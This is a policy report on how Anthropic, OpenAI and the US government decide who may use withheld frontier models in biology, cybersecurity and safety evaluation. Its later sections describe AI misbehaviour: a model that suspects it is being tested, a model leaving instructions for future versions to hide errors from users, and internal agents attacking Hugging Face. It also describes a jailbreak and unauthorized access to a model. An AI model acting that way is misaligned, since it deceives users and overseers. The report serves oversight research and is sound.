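The government has good reason to be involved because its agencies may know about a foreign weapons program or a suspicious buyer that a company could not discover from an application form. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. After the government suspended Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic needed official approval to restore the model to US organisations.

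But limiting access to US organisations is a crude safeguard. A laboratory's country is little evidence of whether it has secure freezers or a sound reason for its experiment, and the limit excluded many of the scientists who work closest to tropical diseases. In September, a US laboratory could at least be considered for access to Mythos 5.1, but a Brazilian laboratory studying dengue could not get it, even if its biosafety record was stronger.

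### OpenAI's special access program

OpenAI also loosens its safeguards for some biologists through its *Life science research special access program*, which is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls, other signs of good governance, and intended use of the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block some content. OpenAI acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

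Both companies judge the people and the purpose, and both keep some limits after approval. OpenAI's emphasis on institutions has a clear advantage, because a university or drug company can have a biosafety officer, controlled laboratories and the power to discipline staff. But it leaves out independent scientists and small groups that have no agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals as well as organisations. Its page for Mythos 5.2 sometimes describes the users as vetted organisations and sometimes as vetted life scientists, so it is unclear whether a scientist can still apply alone.

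OpenAI has also developed GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research. If a developer restricts a specialist model to vetted biologists, it does not need to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones for the whole public. It still has to screen questions to its general models if those models have biology capabilities that someone could misuse.

### Five blocked cases and the problem of intent

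In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of research it had blocked over fears about biological weapons. News reports differ on the most important point, which is whether its models were being used to create potential weapons or only could have been. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters article, said Anthropic had found examples where its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments*, based on the same Reuters article, said the company had stopped multiple scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons.

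The Reuters wording is about what the work might have led to, and an experiment can be dangerous even if the person planning it only wants to publish a paper. Engadget's wording implies that the scientists were trying to make weapons, which is a far more serious accusation and needs different evidence.

Reuters also noted some scepticism about the examples. The scepticism is reasonable, because a block prevents anyone from learning what the user would have done next. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may both ask how to grow the same virus. An investigator trying to tell them apart would want to examine the laboratory's records, funding and orders for materials, and to speak to the scientists, but a developer that has only the conversation must guess at much of this.

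Anthropic also stood to gain from the disclosure, because biologists had complained about its safeguards for months and examples of dangerous research made the safeguards look necessary. This motive does not make the examples false. Anthropic may have had to leave out technical details that would have convinced specialists, since the same details could help an attacker. An independent biosecurity expert with access to the full conversations could check the examples without publishing anything dangerous.

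Even if all five were real attempts to build a weapon, they could not show how well the safeguards work overall. Judging that would require knowing how many harmless projects Anthropic blocked for each dangerous one, and how many dangerous ones it missed.

The cases support vetting that goes beyond credentials. If the users were scientists, a check of their degrees and employers might have given them access. Staff at a verification program can ask for an explanation, phone the institution's biosafety officer and approve part of a project, whereas a classifier must judge the text alone within seconds. Those steps could have protected the public from a dangerous user or cleared the name of one whose work was legitimate.

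### A developer that also does biology

Anthropic is becoming a biology company as well as a supplier to biologists. In June 2026 it launched Claude Science, a research workbench that combines scientific databases, coding tools and computing power. It also announced its own preclinical drug programs, which cover the work done before a drug is first tested in people. According to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026), these programs will focus on neglected diseases that drug companies do not see as attractive targets.

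Anthropic has since confirmed that it runs a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, compared its approach to that of most biotech companies, which do some laboratory work themselves and some with partners. A spokesperson later said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Business Standard also reports that Anthropic bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, and that the chief executive of the drug company Novartis sits on Anthropic's board. Anthropic has not yet run a clinical trial.

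So Anthropic may have to decide whether another laboratory can use Mythos for research that competes with its own. It could reject or delay a rival's application and cite biosecurity. The rival would struggle to challenge this, because a developer can legitimately refuse to explain exactly which part of a project it considers dangerous.

Anthropic also has a head start even if its access decisions are fair. In August, its safeguards still diverted outside biologists' questions about molecular design. Within weeks, it published the results of its own molecular design work with Mythos 5.1. Testing a model before offering it to others is normal and necessary, but in biology the tests can produce valuable discoveries, such as a molecule that binds a drug target unusually well.

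Applications give Anthropic another advantage. To judge a high-risk project, Anthropic needs to know what the applicant plans to do and why, and it may then hold a month of the team's questions and results. An employee who saw both that material and Anthropic's own drug plans could learn which targets looked promising or which approaches had failed. The usage policy also restricts some potential competitors, since it forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without Anthropic's permission. A biotech company would need that permission to improve its own protein design model with Claude's designs.

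No evidence has emerged that Anthropic has refused a scientific rival access for commercial reasons, and it has incentives to grant access. It earns money when approved biologists use Mythos, and published discoveries make the model more attractive to other customers. Its focus on neglected diseases should also limit competition with large drug companies, but less so with universities and charities, which do much of the research on those diseases and may care a great deal about who makes a discovery first.

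The same incentives could also make Anthropic too lenient. It might treat an application from a large drug company that spends heavily on Claude more favourably than one from a small university team with better biosafety. If the government is involved, a security agency may catch a dangerous applicant, but it has no particular reason to notice that Anthropic has favoured a customer or delayed a competitor.

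Drug companies face a milder version of this conflict. Chimerix was protecting its trials when it refused to supply brincidofovir to Josh Hardy, but it was not competing with him. Janssen asked an outside committee to recommend which myeloma patients should get its scarce drug daratumumab, even though it had no stake in who was chosen. Anthropic has a stronger reason than Janssen did to seek outside advice when an applicant works on the same disease or target as its own scientists.

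Anthropic could start by keeping applications and stored research data away from the staff who run its drug programs. If it refused a competing laboratory, an outside panel with biosecurity expertise could review the refusal, with access to the confidential reasons. Panel members would need to have no ties to Anthropic or to the applicant's competitors.

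## Cyber defenders and government approval of users

Some cyber defenders were using Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it in April 2026, whereas no program gave any biologists access to Mythos until late August. Anthropic chose those defenders itself. By the end of June, the US government was also deciding who could use the most capable models, and it explained its choices far less than Anthropic did.

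### The case for letting defenders in first

Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, but the people who maintain a program can fix a flaw for everyone who uses it. If defenders get a strong model several months before attackers get an equally good one, they can fix many flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

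One of the flaws described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Withholding the model from everyone would have left both flaws in place for the next capable model to find.

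The head start helps only if users install the patches. Attackers can also study a published patch to find where the flaw was, so people who update late may be in more danger than before. Even so, the argument is stronger for software than for biology, because a company can send a patch to millions of computers in days, much faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine.

### Project Glasswing

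Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

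On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

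When places are limited, it makes sense to give the first ones to whoever maintains the code that the most people depend on. One vendor's patch can protect every hospital that uses its product. But under this rule, hospitals' own security teams would be among the last to get access, and a vendor can't fix a hospital's badly configured network.

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's capabilities to more defenders without letting them prompt the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model towards harmful work. A tool that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a patch or a security alert is much harder to misuse. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its own scanner, Claude Security, and began working with security companies to build it into their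 products.

This is a good way to reach organisations that could never pass a demanding vetting process. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code that the customer owns, but open-source code is an awkward case because anyone can copy it, and a list of its flaws would help an attacker as much as it would help the maintainer.

### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into an expanded version of its Cyber Verification Program. The older version had a single level of access, which loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. The new version includes Mythos and has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Anthropic said that Glasswing members would move to the highest tier, Specialized Access.

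| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Security controls | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems; writing exploits | Testing firms and in-house or government red teams; up to 75 users each | Phishing-resistant login, organisation-controlled devices, background checks, limits on outgoing network traffic | Two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews |
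| Specialized | Authorised high-risk attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations that can show permission to test such systems and explain what the Red Team tier blocks; up to 25 users each | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | None |

Phishing-resistant login uses something a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. Anthropic will require it for the Defense tier too from 15 December 2026.

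Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic wants evidence of experience that it can check independently. An established testing firm can point to an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

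Asking about permission as well as skill makes sense for dual-use work, because a criminal may have the same certificates as an honest tester but will seldom have the system owner's consent. However, organisations vouch for their own security controls and for that consent, and Anthropic describes no routine inspection of either.

As in its biology program, Anthropic keeps members' data to monitor for misuse. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data or devices, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious intent, but that rule will catch only careless attackers. Approval loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a member still needs to be in Anthropic's separate biology program to do restricted work on viruses.

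Members may use the program only for their own security unless Anthropic separately approves each service they offer to customers. This restriction affects small hospitals and utilities, which may hire a security firm because they have no team of their own. The firm's staff can use Claude on a customer's behalf once Anthropic approves the service, but the customer may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

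### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access in OpenAI's program. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, after stronger verification.

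OpenAI demonstrated the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model declined to write a working exploit. The version for verified defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and broke into a test service.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners got a stronger model than any Anthropic sold to the public. Defenders whom OpenAI turned away could still use GPT-5.5 for ordinary security work, but defenders outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at all. Anthropic's new tiers give approved users both a stronger model and looser safeguards.

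Like Anthropic, OpenAI requires phishing-resistant login for its most permissive models. An organisation can meet this requirement by stating that its own login system is phishing-resistant. OpenAI still blocks requests from verified defenders to do things such as steal passwords, deploy malware and attack other people's systems.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. At a partner bank, the model helped staff stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

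The most informative result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference in the same product suggests a large gap in capability between the two models.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. Because the model often rated flaws as more serious than they were, people still had to decide what to fix first.

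Fixing the flaws was much slower. Maintainers had patched 75, or 14%, of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about. The figure was bound to be low so early, because the industry normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

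Companies using Claude Security with the publicly available Opus 4.7 had meanwhile patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic did not give the severity of these flaws, so the two totals can't be compared directly. It attributed the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Without more people to write and check patches, a stronger model would mostly add to those projects' backlog of unpatched flaws.

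### How outsiders reached Mythos in April

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They guessed the model's location, according to reports cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim that the group had got in through an outside vendor's systems.

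The group apparently did no harm, but people with worse intentions might have found the same way in. Careful vetting of Microsoft or Cisco does not help if a stranger can reach the model through a contractor. The security controls in Anthropic's new tiers make stolen passwords and keys less useful, but they protect less against weaknesses in a vendor's own systems, and each additional vendor adds another possible way in.

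Monitoring for misuse would probably not have caught the group either. A classifier that detects hacking is unlikely to flag someone who asks about other things. To find such users, a developer has to check who is using the model as well as what they ask it to do.

### The June directive and the approved list

The Commerce Department issued the 12 June order against foreign nationals that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to a US official cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

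The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under these rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so an engineer in California could lose access because of their nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

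Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

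These flaws were simple, but that does not prove that the government overreacted, since a minor demonstration can point to a larger weakness. However, a jailbreak of Fable was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, because Anthropic had already given them a version with fewer cyber safeguards so that they could look for flaws.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let organisations on a list attached to a letter to Anthropic use Mythos 5 again. The permission included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 organisations regained access. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical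 infrastructure.

After the letter, access to Mythos 5 depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. A French engineer at an American company could use it again only if the company was on the approved list. This was an improvement, since a company can check its staff and supervise their work. It also weakens the case for the original order, because two weeks after issuing it, the government accepted that safeguards at approved organisations were enough for the foreign staff it had barred.

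The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. This explanation gave other developers little idea of how to avoid a similar order.

### Approved customers for GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6, its next model, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

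The preview began the next day with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. Officials share responsibility for the choice of companies if they approved each one, but OpenAI may have chosen alone and then informed them. Either way, a developer that limits a launch at the government's request is unlikely to include a company that officials oppose.

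OpenAI gave no priority for the preview to defenders it had already vetted. *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* stated that membership of Trusted Access for Cyber did not provide access. OpenAI invited selected organisations that had an OpenAI account representative. Individuals were ineligible, and there was no application form or waiting list for other organisations.

OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it, arguing that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others and should not become the long-term default. It accepted the preview as the quickest route to a general release. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 to ordinary ChatGPT users, including those with free accounts.

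### The executive order and Gold Eagle

President Trump had already ordered officials to create a more regular process. He signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order applies to "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold that the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to set through a classified testing process. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

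Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the events of June showed that the government had other ways to stop a release. After the 12 June directive, developers may not feel free to refuse.

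The review could also shorten the defenders' head start. If their lead is 6 to 12 months, a full 30-day review would take a twelfth to a sixth of it, unless the developer would have spent that month on its own tests anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to carry out the review alongside other work.

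The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) announced in July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws, coordinates checks on them, and helps defenders decide what to fix first. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and that open-source software providers take part.

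Gold Eagle does not give anyone access to a withheld model, but it could spare defenders without access from having to find every flaw themselves. It also addresses the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. However, The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* notes that nothing in the announcement suggests the program can force a company to fix a flaw. According to SecurityWeek, the White House has not specified which companies participate, which AI models they use or how the program ranks flaws. A small maintainer therefore can't tell whether a report will get attention.

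### What applicants could learn and what they could challenge

Anthropic published the clearest criteria, though only in October. A testing firm can now read what evidence it needs, which controls it must have and roughly how long a decision should take. A firm that Anthropic turns down can keep using public models and any lower tier it qualifies for, and can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

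Reapplying helps when the applicant left something out, but Anthropic also judges the new application, and it describes no independent review. In July it acknowledged that it needed a way to correct mistakes. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page had a section headed "Appeals", where the company warned that it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake.

The government published much less. GovConWire, citing The Epoch Times, reported that the Commerce Department did not say how many organisations would regain access to Mythos 5 or what the criteria were for choosing them. A company left off the list could ask Anthropic or the department to reconsider, but it had no published standard to cite. Organisations that wanted GPT-5.6 had no way to apply, so they could not get a formal refusal.

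The framework under the executive order did not fix this. Major AI companies agreed to it at a White House meeting with officials in early August, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the list of trusted partners. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that companies outside the process, researchers and US allies would have to guess how the framework worked. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released it in September.

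The executive order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so an excluded defender cannot use the order itself to demand access, an explanation or a hearing. Such clauses are routine and do not remove rights under other laws.

### Winners, maintainers and allies

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the main commercial objection. Security companies used to compete mostly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Competitors of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had reason to worry, because both security vendors were among Glasswing's first partners.

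Anthropic also had a financial interest, because it planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens after their free credits ran out. Selective access lets a developer earn money from a model it considers too dangerous for the public. This does not mean Anthropic chose participants corruptly, and its focus on widely used code would have led it to many large technology companies anyway. But most of the partners are unnamed, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied that standard evenly.

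Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing. Such a body could also take over choosing partners. Moving that decision to the White House does not solve the problem, because officials can have favourites too. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules. A coalition from the left and the right wants the government to publish them. Officials had largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the framework.

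People who maintain open-source software have a different complaint: many are short of time. From the start they could ask Anthropic for access through a separate program, and since October individual maintainers have been able to apply for the Defense tier. In August Anthropic also announced a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security. But the credits pay for use of the model, and maintainers would probably benefit more from funding for people to check reports and write patches.

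The executive order directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These operators are the least likely to have a red team or a contact at OpenAI. Most of them would benefit more from a tool that returns a tested patch than from direct access to Mythos.

Allied countries depend on decisions they cannot influence. The June shutdown came ten days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing to more countries, and Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so partners that still had the older Mythos Preview should have been able to continue their work. But in September, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations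 in the United States.

Keeping allies waiting also harms Americans. People in Warsaw and Chicago use the same operating systems, browsers and video software, so a Polish engineer who finds a flaw in one can protect users in both cities. An attacker who breaks into a foreign supplier may also be able to reach its American customers.

The security case for a small group is still serious. The April incident happened when only about 50 organisations were supposed to have the model. If Anthropic had admitted thousands of organisations at once, it would have had more vendors to check and more accounts to watch, and a single thief could have used the model to attack all of them. The government can also check applicants against intelligence that developers lack, as it can in biology.

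Some secrecy is reasonable for similar reasons. Publishing the NSA's tests could show adversaries which attacks the agency fears most, and publishing a list of every organisation with Mythos would show thieves where to look. Neither reason justifies hiding the general criteria for choosing partners, the number approved or how to contest a refusal. Anthropic's October rules state what applicants must prove without explaining how to attack anything. They might help an impostor prepare a better application, but Anthropic can still check the evidence against public registries and accreditation lists.

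## Safety researchers and independent evaluators

Safety researchers mostly want to examine a withheld model, whereas biologists and cyber defenders want to use it for their work. Safety researchers want to know whether the model deceives people, whether its developer's monitoring would catch it, and whether the developer is right about its risks. They often can't find this out by testing the public version. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were internal to OpenAI, so nobody could have discovered their behaviour by testing ChatGPT.

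Developers have their own safety teams, who know the systems better than outsiders do. But *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out that speed and commercial pressure can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. Outside evaluators can check the developer's tests, run different ones and supply skills its staff lack. They may also be freer than employees to publish bad news.

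### What each question requires

The access an evaluator needs depends on the research question. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers about their needs. They sorted access into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting information about how the developer made it.

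Sampling means sending prompts automatically and reading the answers, sometimes along with the probability the model gave to each possible next word or part of a word. This is enough access to measure how many biology questions a model gets right or how often it lies in a staged scenario. Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many evaluations in 2023 but might not be for later models. Their caution looks justified, because Mythos 5.2 often writes that it suspects it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in a staged scenario weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

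Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. A researcher who suspects that a model is hiding an ability can train it briefly on correct solutions. If its score jumps after a few dozen examples, the model could probably do the task already, because so little training is unlikely to teach a new skill. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, so developers have reason to be wary of offering it.

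Interpretability research needs some of the deepest access because it involves inspecting and modifying a model's internals. This includes reading and changing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. If researchers find a pattern of activations that appears whenever a model recognises a test, for example, they can suppress the pattern, repeat the test and see whether the model behaves worse. They could not control the pattern this way with prompts alone.

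To find out why a model behaves as it does, researchers need information from the developer, such as the training data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users. An outsider would need the saved copies and the training records to learn when this started and what had rewarded it.

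The taxonomy lists 19 forms of access but does not include access to a model without safeguards, which evaluators now often need to test for dangerous abilities. If a classifier blocks their request, they learn only about the classifier, not the model behind it, which is what someone who stole the weights would have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give evaluators, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safety mitigations.

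Bucknall and Trager found that researchers had dropped some projects because they could not get suitable models. They recommended that developers offer a "research API", a remote service that would provide more than the commercial one, including fine-tuning, families of related models and continued access to old versions so that others could repeat a study. Each researcher would get the minimum access the work required. Minimum access is a sensible default, but researchers often can't tell in advance what they will need. For example, they may find that they need a model's training records only after it gives an odd answer.

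### Making deeper access secure

Deeper access gives thieves more to steal. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a task force on the problem with Google's support, and Hurel and colleagues drew on its workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They identify seven security risks of outside evaluation:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its outputs
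- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The paper rates these risks for six types of access, which range from simply querying the model to accessing its internals, its training data and the computers that run it. It matches the risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls and assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

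This helps because "security" on its own is too vague a reason for refusing a researcher. If the developer fears that access will continue for too long, it can set an expiry date. If it fears theft of the weights, it can keep them on its own servers and let the researcher run experiments there. However, the framework is voluntary, so a developer can agree with all of it and still refuse access. It also does not cover evaluations by government regulators.

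### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. The companies then negotiated with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, reported that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control, partly because they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic said that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

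Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when a question depends on them.

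Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it has defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

No other evaluator has these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Biologists and biosecurity experts have both wanted an outside check on the chapter's claims, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

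OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi collected their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
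| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
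| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

At Anthropic, METR can look across the company's risks, incidents and practices. OpenAI's assessors each have an agreed topic, and thezvi notes that none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A narrow question can produce a clearer answer, especially in six weeks, but an assessor who is allowed to examine only one training run is unlikely to find a problem in another.

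Evaluators' contact with staff differs too. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, while Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

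OpenAI also has more control over the evidence that reaches the public. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can at least know that information is missing.

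Evaluators may also have to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings become public. A delay makes sense for a new jailbreak, which attackers could copy, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model misleads its users, who would be safer if they knew.

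OpenAI and Anthropic could probably each end their arrangements with these evaluators. Apollo's and Transluce's engagements have end dates, and OpenAI could simply not renew them. METR depends on Anthropic for its offices, hardware and logins. Both developers have signed the White House Accord on superintelligence, and IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's commitments under it include independent assessment of its safety controls. Those commitments may make it awkward for OpenAI to stop assessments altogether, but it could more easily replace a troublesome assessor with a friendlier one.

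### What evaluators have found

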